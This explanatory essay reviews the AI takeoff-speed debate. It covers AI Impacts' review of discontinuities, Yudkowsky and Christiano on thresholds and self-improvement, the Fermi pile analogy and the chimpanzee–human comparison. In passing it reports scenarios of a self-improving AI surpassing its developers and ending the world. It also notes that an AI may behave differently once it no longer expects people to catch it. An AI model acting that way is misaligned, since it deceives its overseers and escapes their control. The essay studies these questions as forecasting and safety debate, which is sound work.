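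AI Impacts would take the argument more seriously if somebody found a technology that started high on an interesting measure without a jump in any broader one, if history showed that valuable technologies tend to start high or cause jumps, or if there were new reasons to expect this of AGI in particular. The reply is good but incomplete, because it moves the whole question to the broader measure. Profit is a broad measure that people have long pursued, but a jump in AI's abilities might not show up in it until somebody sells the results. AI Impacts concedes that it may have systematically failed to look properly at very broad measures when unusual technologies arrive.

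The uneven-skills argument also applies when a machine first replaces a person. A car has to be adequate at every part of driving before anyone lets it drive alone. By then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety might improve suddenly when self-driving cars become common. Likewise, the first AI that can do the whole range of human work might be far better than people at much of it.

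The group replies that the same thing should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, yet such replacements are common and large jumps are rare. It adds that people rarely have to replace the human all at once. For example, cars won't suddenly navigate better when they drive themselves, because drivers already use computers to navigate. The group would change its view if it had overlooked a pattern of such jumps elsewhere, or if there were reasons to expect them with AGI even though people can combine AI with human work.

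The review also mentions speed as an exception. A computer that thinks quickly but can't drive safely can't make a human driver think faster. Suppose an AI does 95% of a job almost instantly and a person does the remaining 5% at the usual pace. The job then takes a twentieth of the time it used to. When the AI learns the last part, the speedup may go from twentyfold to a thousandfold. The change could also be gradual, since an AI that does 97.5% of the job gives a fortyfold speedup and one that does 99% gives a hundredfold speedup. Speed therefore leads to a sudden change only if the AI learns the last few percent all at once, for instance because they depend on one skill. This condition deserves more attention than the single sentence the review gives the exception.

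### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind announced in late 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. AI Impacts had heard, but not investigated, claims that it was a discontinuity, at least in playing several games with one system. If so, similar technologies might be unusually prone to jumps. But AI Impacts questioned whether anyone had cared enough about playing several games with one system to work on it before, and noted that one jump among many areas of steady progress would be weak evidence about where to expect another.

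AI Impacts said it would expect more discontinuities around AGI if recent AI progress had included at least one substantial discontinuity on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. Its estimate would rise by more than the extra case alone justified, because the case would also suggest that the popular expectation of jumps was well founded, even though nobody had managed to state a good argument for it. This is generous to the other side, and it makes the lack of an investigation more serious. One reader on LessWrong complained that the review seemed to have started from its conclusion, and named AlphaZero as the only item that didn't lean the same way and the one most worth expanding.

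People still disagreed about the size of the jump years later. In a published 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano said Yudkowsky was overestimating AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program. He asked what Yudkowsky thought a graph of chess engines' strength over time would look like, and whether it would show a noticeable jump when neural networks arrived. A commenter on Alexander's blog was unimpressed by this kind of defence. He wrote that DeepMind's internal ratings may well have been smooth over four of the 54 years of research on computer Go, but that one can always find afterwards some measure and period that a straight line fits.

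### Many weak arguments

Like Christiano's essay, the review assesses whether each argument is compelling on its own. Most of the arguments describe different ways a jump could happen, and any one would be enough, so the total chance of a jump is larger than the chance of it happening in any one of those ways.

AI Impacts treats some of the eleven arguments as variants of others, and merging those leaves eight. Deployment scaling only amplifies other jumps, and AlphaZero is evidence rather than a cause, which leaves six possible causes. If each had an independent 5% chance of producing a jump, the chance of at least one would be about 26%. At 1% each, it would be about 6%. The group never gave figures like these, and "weak" could describe either chance, so several arguments it found weak could together support a substantial probability of a jump.

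The review's answer is spread across several places. Many ordinary products are cheap to copy, feed back into their own improvement, or have uneven strengths compared with the older processes they replace. If those features often caused jumps, jumps would be common, and they aren't. The low starting figure therefore already reflects most of the ways ordinary technologies could jump, so counting them again for AGI would be a mistake. The figure does not reflect a technology that has all of these features strongly at the same time. Perhaps no other technology ever has, in which case the record of ordinary ones would be a poor guide.

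### Are all technologies the right comparison?

Yudkowsky first commented on the review on Twitter in 2018, saying that it raised the level of debate by a lot but that many of its steps needed more detail. The review pointed out that evolution wasn't aiming at scientific ability, but he did not see how this answered the observation that hominids got better at it so quickly.

More generally, he complained that he could not tell which of two arguments parts of the review were making. One is that average rates of technological progress are evidence about how results follow from effort at a particular step. The other only puts the whole development of AGI into a reference class and then demands a great deal of proof from anyone who thinks it doesn't belong there.

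The complaint is fair for some of the replies but not others. The reply about audio players gives a reason why copying doesn't produce a jump, and anyone can check whether that reason applies to AI. The reply about feedback loops is only that most of them have little effect. AI Impacts similarly answers the one-algorithm argument by noting that society has invented many simple things before, which won't persuade someone who thinks intelligence is unlike those things.

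Soares objected to the framing because he was concerned with new systems that learn much faster than old ones. His example was AlphaZero, which he said was not just AlphaGo with a little more training, because DeepMind had taken the design apart and rebuilt it. Grace clarified in a Facebook reply that she meant jumps from one system to the next. The chess ratings fit her meaning, since each entry is a finished program, and they also include new designs of the kind that interested Soares. But they can't show whether a future design will differ more from its predecessor than Rybka 3 did from Rybka 2.3.1.

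Chess may be a poor sample of AI. Another LessWrong commenter argued that a long and consistent record is a sign of unusually slow progress, because people soon stop measuring a problem that computers solve quickly. Søren Elverlin, who belonged to an AI safety reading group, suggested comparing AGI with algorithms rather than with all technologies, because clever insights play a larger part in their history. His example was the multiplication of matrices, which are tables of numbers. Christiano replied that Strassen's shortcut was slower than the textbook method for every matrix that anyone could have multiplied in the 1970s. Elverlin conceded that a history of algorithms gives a highly biased view, so algorithms are not obviously a better guide than technologies in general.

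The size of the starting figure is uncertain too. The group found about five verified cases, but the review doesn't give the number of technologies searched, so the rate is unknown. A commenter on *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* checked a sample of 50 technologies and found a rate of big discontinuities "much higher than 5%". That result can fit with a low starting figure, because the commenter's rate may cover jumps at any time, while the review is concerned with the period around AGI. If a fifth of technologies jump once at some point in a century, the chance of a jump in any particular decade is about 2%. But this calculation assumes that jumps are spread evenly over the century. If technologies tend to jump when they first begin to work properly, the chance for AGI would be much higher.

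People may hold their starting figures for reasons that no sample would change. *Continuity Assumptions*, a LessWrong essay, offers the guess that these intuitions come more from how people do mathematics than from observing the world, and that able researchers can often reinterpret a new case to fit what they already believe. If so, the review probably convinced few people who had already thought hard about the question, though it could persuade newcomers.

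The group has hardly changed its text since. The version on its original site opens with "We aren't convinced by any of the arguments we've seen" for a large discontinuity. Its current page, last edited in September 2023, instead says "We do not know of seemingly compelling arguments". The newer wording is slightly stronger, since an argument can seem compelling without convincing the reader. Both versions call the matter an open question because many thinkers disagree. In 2018, Grace found none of the arguments on her list very compelling yet, but many people who had thought about the subject gave substantial probability to a takeoff in which one small group or system pulls ahead of everyone else, "so I am probably missing things".

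## The reply that small improvements can cross a threshold

AI Impacts found few large jumps in the record of technology. Yudkowsky replies that a technology can improve in small, even steps while most of its effects arrive at once. This happens when the improvements cross a threshold past which a small gain in capability produces a large gain in effect. The earlier systems exist, but they don't change much. His reply doesn't depend on large jumps being common, and it also applies to Christiano's argument.

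In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky objects that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact, because a small improvement can cross a threshold. A system that thinks nearly as well as its successor may achieve little if only certain levels of ability have large effects. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval causes the delay. A system that can improve itself may also turn a small lead into an enormous one.

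Yudkowsky illustrated self-improvement with a story about a laboratory whose AI becomes somewhat better at rebuilding AIs. The excited staff give it ten times the computing power, and it surpasses them. He insisted that his view didn't depend on this story. He offered it only as a possible case where Christiano's premise holds but his conclusion fails. The story shows that the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow from the premise, but Christiano claimed only that it usually holds. To dispute that, Yudkowsky needs real cases, and he gave several.

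### The Wright Flyer, Bitcoin and Amazon

The Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 Flyer, but, as Yudkowsky pointed out, these weren't machines that flew 80% slower. Although the brothers had already flown gliders, powered flight did have a threshold, because a wing's lift grows with the square of its speed. A machine that reaches 95% of its take-off speed has only about 90% of the lift it needs and stays on the ground. Crossing the threshold had little effect at first, because aeroplanes needed years of further work before they mattered much to travel or war. The Flyer therefore shows that what a machine can do may change suddenly, but it is a poor example of a sudden change in impact, which is what the 95% argument is about.

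Bitcoin is a better example, for a reason Yudkowsky gave later in the same conversation. He said that a 10% better version of e-gold, an earlier digital currency backed by gold, would not have been enough because e-gold was already illegal. Somebody had to come up with Bitcoin. E-gold depended on a company that the authorities could prosecute, and Bitcoin did not. A currency nearly as hard to shut down as Bitcoin would still have been shut down. Bitcoin had to cross that threshold to survive, but the money still came gradually.

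Yudkowsky's challenge to name an earlier company with nearly all of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value is the weakest of the three, because a shop's value depends on its rivals. If two online shops sell the same books and one is 5% better, most customers may choose the better one, leaving the other with almost no sales. Yet if the better shop had never existed, customers would have lost only a little. Yudkowsky conceded something close to this, saying that whole industries do sometimes make money on the way to their final technology. The Amazon example is therefore weak evidence about when AI would start to affect world output. It is better evidence about how unevenly the gains might fall among AI developers, which matters for whether one of them could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

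Yudkowsky relies most on the gap between chimpanzees and humans, a case that involves a particular claim about general intelligence. His other main example comes from physics, where the threshold is easy to calculate.

### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky told the story in a 2008 blog post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. The physicist Enrico Fermi's team stacked layers of graphite and uranium into a large pile in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons from one split that cause another. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers.

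On 2 December 1942, with the 57th layer in place, the team began pulling out a control rod that absorbed neutrons. After each pull the radiation rose and then levelled off, at one point exactly where Fermi had said it would. In the afternoon he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that this time the reading would keep climbing. At a *k* of 1.0006, the radiation doubled every two minutes for the 28 minutes he let the pile run, an increase of about 16,000-fold.

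It levelled off before because each neutron led to an average of *k* neutrons in the next generation, with *k* below 1. A generation is the time one round of splits takes to cause the next. If a steady source adds one neutron per generation, the total settles at 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*). The pile therefore multiplies its source by 10 when *k* is 0.9, by 100 at 0.99, and by 1,000 at 0.999. If *k* is above 1, the total keeps growing. Even without a source, a chain grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 generations when *k* is 1.001, while at 0.999 it shrinks to about one 22,000th of its starting size.

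The table shows how many neutrons the steady source would sustain after different numbers of generations.

| *k* | After 100 generations | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 95 | 632 | 1,000 |
| 1.001 | 105 | 1,717 | about 22 million |

A smooth change in the uranium can therefore cause an enormous change in the output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a "threshold effect" in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website for their 2025 book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They stress that the underlying mechanics hardly change at the critical point, and that the neutrons don't suddenly hit harder. The example shows that effects need not be gradual just because each technical step is small.

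But the table also shows that the threshold takes many generations to appear. After 100 generations, the piles at 0.999 and 1.001 differ by only about a tenth, and for any fixed number of generations, the output rises smoothly with *k*. Whether AI has a threshold of this kind depends partly on how many rounds of improvement can happen before people change something else.

The example doesn't show that AI research behaves like a pile, and Yudkowsky acknowledged this in 2008. A pile repeats the same reaction, but nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice, so each round needs a new idea. He therefore didn't expect a self-improving AI to grow at a smooth, calculable rate like a pile's, but he thought one could still look at the process broadly and ask about its average multiplication factor.

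One commenter on the post found the analogy awkward for Yudkowsky. Fermi used a powerful theory to predict what would happen at a particular layer. In the dispute about AI, the commenter thought, Hanson was the one claiming to have a theory that made definite predictions, while Yudkowsky was warning that something might upset them. Another commenter defended Yudkowsky but agreed that he had not yet produced a mathematical or physical model that would quantify the threshold. Nearly two decades later, he and Soares still say that nobody knows how far AI is from such a threshold or what lies beyond it. This uncertainty is a good reason not to be confident of a slow takeoff, but a much weaker reason to expect a fast one.

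### Mediocre self-improvement, and how long it lasts

The closest AI counterpart to the nuclear pile is a system that improves itself. Christiano argued that a mediocre self-improver will come before a great one. Yudkowsky replied that this is "straight-up not how simple continuous toy models" of self-improvement work, and pointed to the huge difference between multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001. He accepted that the mediocre version would come first, but disputed how long before the great one it would arrive.

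His historical comparison was human culture. Over the last 10,000 years, people went from being mediocre at improving their own mental systems to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time for evolution. By analogy, a mediocre self-improving AI might come only a month, or an hour, before a great one. The comparison relies on judging cultural progress by an evolutionary timescale. The same period was long for the people making the improvements, who had some 400 generations to do it. If AI takes over from human researchers, the natural timescale for its progress is the pace of their research.

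The pile can also support Christiano's view. Suppose, for illustration, that human researchers are like the steady neutron source and that AI tools multiply their work as the pile multiplies neutrons. If *k* rises by 0.1 a year, research would run at twice human speed five years before the critical point, ten times a year before, and a hundred times about five weeks before. It would reach a thousand times human speed less than four days before the critical point if the multiplied output appeared at once. In practice, research wouldn't have time to speed up that much, because near the critical point the output takes many generations to build up. On these assumptions, people would notice the approach for years. If *k* rose ten times as fast, research would reach double speed only six months before the critical point and tenfold speed only five weeks before. Both men could accept this model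 and still disagree about how fast *k* will rise.

Growth is also slow just past the threshold. A pile with a *k* of 1.0006 needs about 1,160 generations to double. At 1.006 it needs about 116, and at 1.06 only about 12. Someone who adds uranium a little at a time will therefore get a slow runaway before a fast one, which is why Fermi had time to watch the readings and shut the pile down. Christiano made the equivalent claim about AI. If the AI that ends the world can "foom", or improve itself explosively, in a day, then years earlier there was a system that could do it in a month, and that system would have ended the world first.

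This claim assumes that new designs pass the critical point by small margins. Yudkowsky described the decisive system as possibly the first one to exceed a multiplication factor of 1, but a new design could go well past 1 on its first run. An AI could also raise its own multiplication factor as it improved, which a pile of uranium can't do, so it might pass quickly through the range just above 1, where growth is slow.

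Christiano also envisioned rapid progress. In his scenario, AI eventually makes the whole field of AI research, people and machines together, twice as good at making further progress. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, the whole series would be over within a year. He and Yudkowsky differ on how much AI will already have changed the world when that year begins.

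Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano's doubling would never happen if human gatekeepers, such as journal editors, kept approving papers at the same pace. Christiano said that only the overall speed counts, including all the bottlenecks that occur in practice, and that his prediction would be wrong if people ever became the dominant bottleneck. He also thought a hard takeoff "very likely" if people can't or won't use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day become willing. In that case the threshold is what people permit, and the AI may have been good enough for years before then.

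Christiano and Soares continued the exchange in 2022. Christiano said that early AI systems would improve AI in much the way people do, and at about the time they became good at other work. He argued that the field would have increasing returns well before takeoff, so a *k* of 1 wasn't a key threshold. He also recalled Yudkowsky's older idea that people program badly for their general intelligence because no part of their brain is specialised for code, whereas an AI might have such a part. Christiano pointed out that by 2022, the AI systems that wrote code were learning to do so with styles and tools similar to people's.

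Soares replied that his view wasn't particularly based on self-improvement. He guessed that he or Yudkowsky, or both, had at times confused the threshold for self-improvement with other critical thresholds, and apologised. He expected AI to cross whichever threshold came first, and thought that a huge, opaque model's workings might be too messy for it to improve. This departs somewhat from the position quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, in which self-improvement is the sharpest break with the past, though "nowhere near being the only such factor". Another participant defended thresholds without relying on self-improvement, arguing that starting a new science or inventing a new technology is a change from nothing to something, and that one such discovery often leads to others.

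Yudkowsky and Soares now say that their main conclusion, that superintelligence would kill everyone, doesn't require thresholds, only that AIs keep improving until they surpass people, however long that takes. Thresholds matter to them because they shorten the warning. If people wait until AI is slightly better than everyone at every mental task, there may be little time left to act. The 2018 dispute is therefore less important to their overall case, but no less important for deciding how much people can learn from weaker systems.

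### Thresholds in what a capability is worth

Some thresholds come from outside the technology. AI Impacts gives the example of a boat that gradually becomes more seaworthy until, one day, it can reach the next island and its value jumps. AI Impacts calls this a payoff threshold, but replies that metrics people care about directly, such as economic value, should if anything be smoother than technical ones.

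Its example is a gun. Suppose guns can now fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel just over 500 metres per second. Manufacturers then have a reason to build the faster gun even if it costs nearly a hundred times as much to make. When one succeeds, bullet speed may jump, but value for money doesn't, because the gun is much more expensive as well as much better. People put in effort until the cost has offset most of the gain.

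If the cost of the fast gun then halves every year, the buyer gets almost no advantage at first, about twice the old value for money after a year, and four times after two. The full hundredfold gain takes nearly seven years. The threshold still exists, but buyers cross it earlier by spending more, at a time when doing so is barely worthwhile.

This argument works only if manufacturers can cross the threshold early by spending more. Suppose the faster gun would cost a thousand times as much as an ordinary one, so nobody makes it, until a single idea cuts the cost to ten times as much. Guns then give ten times the value for money overnight. Manufacturers must also know that 500 metres per second is special, because nobody spends heavily to reach a threshold they haven't recognised. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the thresholds in AI are unrecognised in this way. Yudkowsky added that spending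 has thresholds too. A slightly worse AI may exist, but its results may not be exciting enough to persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on making it bigger.

AI Impacts admits that the gun argument is theoretical and that the group doesn't know how well evidence supports it. Its one supporting example is the atomic bomb, which brought a jump in explosive power per kilogram but no obvious jump in cost-effectiveness. AI Impacts also argues that even if such jumps were common, someone would still need to explain why AGI in particular should cause one.

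A small improvement might cross a threshold because AGI competes with people. In a world that runs on human labour, a machine slightly worse than a worker might be nearly worthless, while one slightly better might replace a great many workers. AI Impacts calls this the human-competition threshold. It answers that people differ in skill, so there is no single human level to pass, and that a machine's advantage varies by task, so it would overtake people in some tasks long before others.

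How well this answer works depends on how widely the machine's ability, compared with a worker's, varies across tasks. In an economy with 100 equally important tasks, a machine whose ability ranges evenly from half of a typical worker's to one and a half times as much is better at 50 of them. A 10% improvement makes it better at 59. If its ability instead lies between 92% and 99% of the worker's on every task, it is better at none of them, and the same improvement makes it better at all 100. AI Impacts says it would reconsider if the human range turned out to be very narrow in some mental ability that matters everywhere.

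A 95% machine can still be useful in the second economy, because it may be cheaper than a worker or may do part of a job. Christiano argued similarly that by the time people leave a process entirely, they will be improving its output only modestly, so their departure won't suddenly remove a bottleneck. Yudkowsky said that this didn't describe very well how horses disappeared from road vehicles or how people stopped mattering in top-level Go. The disagreement may partly depend on whether one looks at the whole transport industry or at the moment when a carriage no longer needs a horse.

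Sometimes growth is steady and only seems to cross a threshold because people notice it late. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part starts at a thousandth of the rest and doubles every year relative to it, it takes seven years to reach about an eighth and only three more to equal it. Many people would remember the eighth year as the year AI took off, even though the growth rate didn't change. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about bacteria that double every hour. The colony takes a day or two to become visible, then only hours to cover the dish.

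An AI's behaviour may also change abruptly once it no longer expects people to catch it, even if its abilities have improved gradually. Someone who expects smooth progress in performance can accept this, because smooth progress doesn't imply that danger grows smoothly too.

### Learning how to learn

In 2019 Lukas Gloor suggested that the important threshold might be the ability to learn how to learn. He was answering a LessWrong user who had asked where the rebuttals to Christiano and AI Impacts were. He said he wasn't an explicit proponent of fast takeoff who had thought a lot about takeoff speed, and he hoped nobody would become more sceptical of fast takeoff just because his sketch was unconvincing.

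He asked readers to compare two schoolchildren, one who scores 100% on a test and one who scores 95%. The first is slightly more curious, reads more and better books, and uses each to decide what to read next. By the end of university the two are far apart. An AI that could absorb the whole internet but couldn't tell good ideas from bad ones might achieve little, while one slightly above some threshold of judgement might keep getting better at choosing what to read and at learning from it.

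Fast learning could turn a small difference in growth rate into a large gap within months. If one learner's ability grows by 10% a year and another's by 5%, the first is about 1.6 times as able after ten years and ten times as able after fifty. People rarely have fifty years of uninterrupted study, but an AI that learned a hundred times as fast as a person would do the equivalent in six months. As with the pile, the gap widens smoothly, but it grows large quickly because so many rounds fit into a short time.

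Gloor thought there might also be a sharper switch. He imagined putting many copies of his twelve-year-old self in a virtual world where they didn't age, with 1,000 years of experienced time to read the internet and produce something new and useful. He doubted they would have much success. Copies of his nineteen-year-old self would probably fail too, but there was some chance that their work would be extremely useful. He didn't find it evident that the change between those ages would be gradual. At some level of maturity the copies might start dividing their work sensibly and revising methods that stopped working, and this might be "more an on/off thing".

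He recognised that the thought experiment doesn't settle whether the change is sudden. Error correction could make it sudden. A group's work gets worse over time if it adds errors faster than it removes them, and improves without limit if it removes them slightly faster than it adds them, so 1,000 years would greatly magnify a small difference between groups. But developers would probably try something like the fifteen-year-olds between the twelve-year-olds and the nineteen-year-olds, and even an unreliable group might be worth running for 50 years, if not for 1,000.

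Gloor considered the objection that people don't "go foom" after reading books on self-improvement. He suggested that people seldom lack good advice and more often lack the ability to use it. Most readers have also grown up watching others and picking up their habits, so they find little new in the books. An AI just past the threshold might be more like someone who had never seen another person learn and was suddenly given the best advice available.

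He also thought that the same AI would have more effect in a richer environment. An AGI in the Stone Age would have had few useful tools and would have struggled to gain much power. It would have done better in 1995, and better still in 2019, with a mature internet to learn from and act through. The tools people have accumulated are therefore a kind of overhang, like a stock of unused computers. But an AI slightly below the threshold would have the same tools available, so the overhang increases the effect of a jump but doesn't explain why one would happen.

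### New systems on steeper curves

In his version of the reply, Soares expected some new systems to learn along far steeper curves than earlier ones. He compared the steep early part of such a curve to the improvement in Google's search engine as it went from not working at all to working a little. He thought the key disagreement was whether early AGI would improve mainly because existing systems move up their curves or because new systems arrive on steeper ones.

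Suppose the best existing kind of AI doubles in ability every year, and a new kind starts at a tenth of its level but doubles every month. The new kind catches up in less than four months. The two are equal at that moment, so there is no jump, but eight months later the new kind is about 160 times better. People who had extrapolated the old curve would be badly wrong, although neither curve has a break in it.

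Christiano accepted that a new competitor with a faster rate of progress could win big. He thought this depended on whether people launch the new kind while it is still slightly worse than the old or only once it is a big leap forward, and he bet that they would launch it early. He also accepted that individual projects often go from failing to working once somebody learns the right trick, but he thought this rarely happened to the best systems in the field, whose developers had already found the easy tricks. His example of an early launch was Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. He considered the first demonstration almost useless and expected the product to become increasingly important as people improved it.

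Yudkowsky thought that Codex had appeared at a surprisingly high level, and that the next-best coding assistant hadn't been useful. He said he was comparing it with assistants already available to the public, not with earlier prototypes inside OpenAI. In the example above, the company that built the new kind of AI would have almost four months to watch it approach the old one. If the company kept its work private until the new system was better, no one else would see it catching up.

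## The reply that one ingredient of general intelligence is missing

Some people who expect a fast takeoff think that AI is missing one idea, and that more of what it already has can't make up for it. On this view, AI will stay limited until somebody finds the idea, then become general soon afterwards. Christiano called such an idea the "secret sauce", and AI Impacts reviewed much the same claim as the "one algorithm" argument. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Alexander describes a single key insight that takes AIs from "mere brute-force pattern matchers" to "true intelligence", with no gradual progress necessary.

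### The steps of the argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Today's AI lacks an idea that general intelligence depends on.
2. The idea is simple, so one project could find more or less all of it.
3. Systems that have only part of the idea are not general and are worth much less.
4. A system that has all of it soon becomes far more capable than anything before it.

A jump depends on all four steps. If researchers already have the idea, they mainly need more hardware, and AI Impacts notes that people would traditionally expect continuous progress from that. If the idea consists of thirty smaller ideas, different groups will find them in different years and add each one to products they already sell. Capability could still jump if the first twenty-nine did nothing on their own, but that is a much stronger claim than the third step. If a system with most of the idea is mostly general, then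 Christiano's weaker systems are valuable. An essential idea may also work badly at first, so that people spend years improving it while their rivals can see the work.

The whole argument can therefore be unlikely even if each step is likely. If each of the four steps has a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the whole argument has a 24% chance. If each has a 90% chance, the whole argument has a 66% chance.

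AI Impacts lists three reasons why people think intelligence is simple. Evolution found it fairly quickly. The mental moves needed for the board game Go might be nearly all the moves needed for a large class of intellectual work. And existing deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, might already be the right algorithm, needing only hardware and adjustment. The last reason supports the argument's second step but weakens the first, since an idea that researchers already have isn't missing. AI Impacts said it would find the argument compelling if intelligence turned out to be unusually simple even compared with other innovations, and if its search had missed jumps caused by very simple innovations.

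For the third step, *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* offers an analogy with Turing-completeness. A set of rules for manipulating data is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Rules that fall just short can't, however long they run. So there can be a sharp line between what different systems could do in principle, but it is a poor guide to their usefulness. Pocket calculators fall far short of Turing-completeness but still took over a great deal of human arithmetic, while some Turing-complete systems are so slow and awkward that people build them only as curiosities.

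### Chimpanzees and humans

When Christiano asked for historical examples of a secret sauce, Yudkowsky's list included fission weapons, AlphaGo, DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold 2, and, twice, humans and chimpanzees. Most of the case rests on the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Their lineages separated only a few million years ago, and their brains have much in common. Yet Stout and Hecht (2017) think everyone can agree that no other species approaches the extent, diversity and complexity of human culture. Yudkowsky asked where to find the primate that drives a car with only ten times a human's accident rate. If the human brain is roughly a chimpanzee's brain plus one ingredient, AI might now be missing just one ingredient too.

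Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, quotes the details this answer depends on at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Evolution can't look ahead to the skills a creature's distant descendants will need. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain very little from passing on knowledge, even though the group gains enormously. So evolution could have gone a long time without making simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating knowledge. What evolution selects for can also shift quickly when a creature's surroundings change. Christiano thinks nothing similar will happen to AI research as a whole, because developers want useful systems all along and would make the simple changes early.

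AI Impacts also infers from the same answer that someone who selected for human-like success could probably make agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable.

One reader of Christiano's essay raised the harder case of the mathematician John von Neumann, who had a brain of roughly ordinary size but was vastly better than most people at inventing technology. Christiano thought his answer still applied but was weaker, because evolution comes closer to selecting for technical ability in people than in chimpanzees.

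Yudkowsky accepted in 2021 that the curve should look at least somewhat different when people select for generality on purpose. But he argued that evolution, whatever it was selecting for, found a small change that opened many domains at once. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it didn't add many between the chimpanzee-like ancestor and us. The resulting brain, selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, could also handle metallurgy and nuclear physics. He concluded that such a change must exist among the possible designs for a mind. In his transcript with Christiano, he says that "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side".

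He also sketched what the change might be. Chimpanzees already have perception and memory for concepts, events and skills, and humans add some capacity for reflection. A team that assembled the same parts in software could then make the brain a hundred times larger by adding a hundred times as many processors, which evolution couldn't do.

The rejoinder gives good reason to think that such a change exists, but it is much weaker evidence about when AI developers will find it. Christiano's view requires that they first find something less general, though still broad enough to double the world economy, and then not find the more general change for several years. Yudkowsky called this "a specific miracle", but his own view also requires a particular order, in which developers find the general core before narrower systems have spread through the economy. Evolution is a doubtful guide to either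 order, because it had no text written by another species to draw on and did not use gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network by many small corrections. Yudkowsky granted that gradient descent leads somewhat more in Christiano's direction, since it learns shallow patterns across very wide domains.

### Would developers miss what evolution missed?

Ngo reduced the disagreement to two questions. Were there simple changes that would have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture? Will people continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs? He put the probability of yes at 50% for the first and 30% for the second, while admitting that neither question is easy to make precise. If Christiano's answer requires a yes to both, and the two are independent, these estimates give it a 15% chance of being right. Ngo didn't multiply them,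 and he called Christiano's answer plausible but far from fully convincing.

He then considered why chimpanzees never acquired anything like human culture, although he thinks they have pretty good general cognitive and social skills.

| Ngo's possible main explanation | His credence | Bearing on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced culture isn't very useful to a species with weaker general and social skills | 40% | Its value may rise abruptly once those skills improve |
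| Evolution doesn't select for it directly in such a species | 45% | Fits Christiano's answer best |
| It is too complex for such a species to acquire | 15% | Some abilities may come quickly once others are in place |

The top row draws on experiments by Lewis and Laland, which suggest that culture becomes rapidly more useful as copying becomes more accurate. If each attempt to pass on a skill succeeds 90% of the time, the chain lasts ten attempts on average. At 95% it lasts twenty, and at 99% a hundred. The same arithmetic applies to the pile, with the multiplication factor in place of accuracy. A species whose memory and attention improved steadily would benefit little from culture for a long time and then a great deal.

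The explanation in the middle row depends on language being useless to a speaker without a listener. Speakers may also lie, and listeners may not reciprocate. Ngo was not sure these obstacles were large enough, since altruism faces similar ones and evolved anyway, perhaps first among relatives. He still gave the explanation his highest figure, because he could imagine chimpanzees acquiring useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of strong artificial selection.

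Ngo's doubts about developers are more damaging to Christiano. Researchers overlook things too, as when the field of AI dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. Ngo suspects that nobody would have predicted huge gains from cultural learning in chimpanzees without having seen an example of it. Researchers do have humans as an example, but that hasn't taught them much about how human intelligence works.

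Ngo also argues that neural networks differ from most technologies because an automatic training process does most of the designing. Developers may want a general system but be unable to specify one, so they might train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that general skills follow. They would then, like evolution, be failing to select directly for general intelligence.

Growing computing power could make this worse. If an insight adds ten units of ability regardless of computing power, it doubles the ability of a system at ten units but hardly affects one at a thousand. If the insight instead doubles whatever ability the computing power provides, it adds ten units to the small system and a thousand to the large one, so the jump is bigger the later somebody finds it. Ngo's best guess was that AI used to be in the first situation and that the second had become more plausible, but he was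 very uncertain about both.

Readers interpreted Ngo's chimpanzee question differently. A reply on the Alignment Forum, *Are there simple changes to chimps*, answers that of course there were, since humans evolved. In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, another reader took a yes as evidence for fast takeoff, because simple changes to neural networks might then bring huge gains too. Ngo had counted a yes in Christiano's favour. A yes can support either side, because both agree that a simple change made a great difference and disagree about whether people would have made it sooner. The dispute therefore depends almost entirely on the question about developers.

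In a footnote, Ngo gives one of the better arguments for Christiano's view. An animal must be competent at everything its survival requires, so a brilliant ability can't make up for a missing one. An AI can be useful despite missing abilities because people can fill the gaps. A system that writes good code but can't plan a project can still earn money working with a person who plans. So even if researchers overlook a big idea for years, the systems they sell in the meantime may become steadily more useful.

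### Culture accumulates, and AI starts inside it

Quintin Pope's explanation of the human jump puts less weight on the brain. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* responds to the idea that an AI's abilities might suddenly spread to many domains at once, which people at MIRI call a sharp left turn. He argues that each generation of animals collectively goes through billions of steps of learning, but when they die, only the small changes in their genes carry over. Humans teach and imitate, so much of what one generation learns reaches the next.

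If that is what happened, humans rose suddenly because they went from losing knowledge to keeping it. AI can't repeat that change in the same form, because developers train language models on a large part of what people have written down, and they keep the trained model, its code and their notes when they build the next one. An AI slightly worse than a person at learning can still start with most of that written knowledge.

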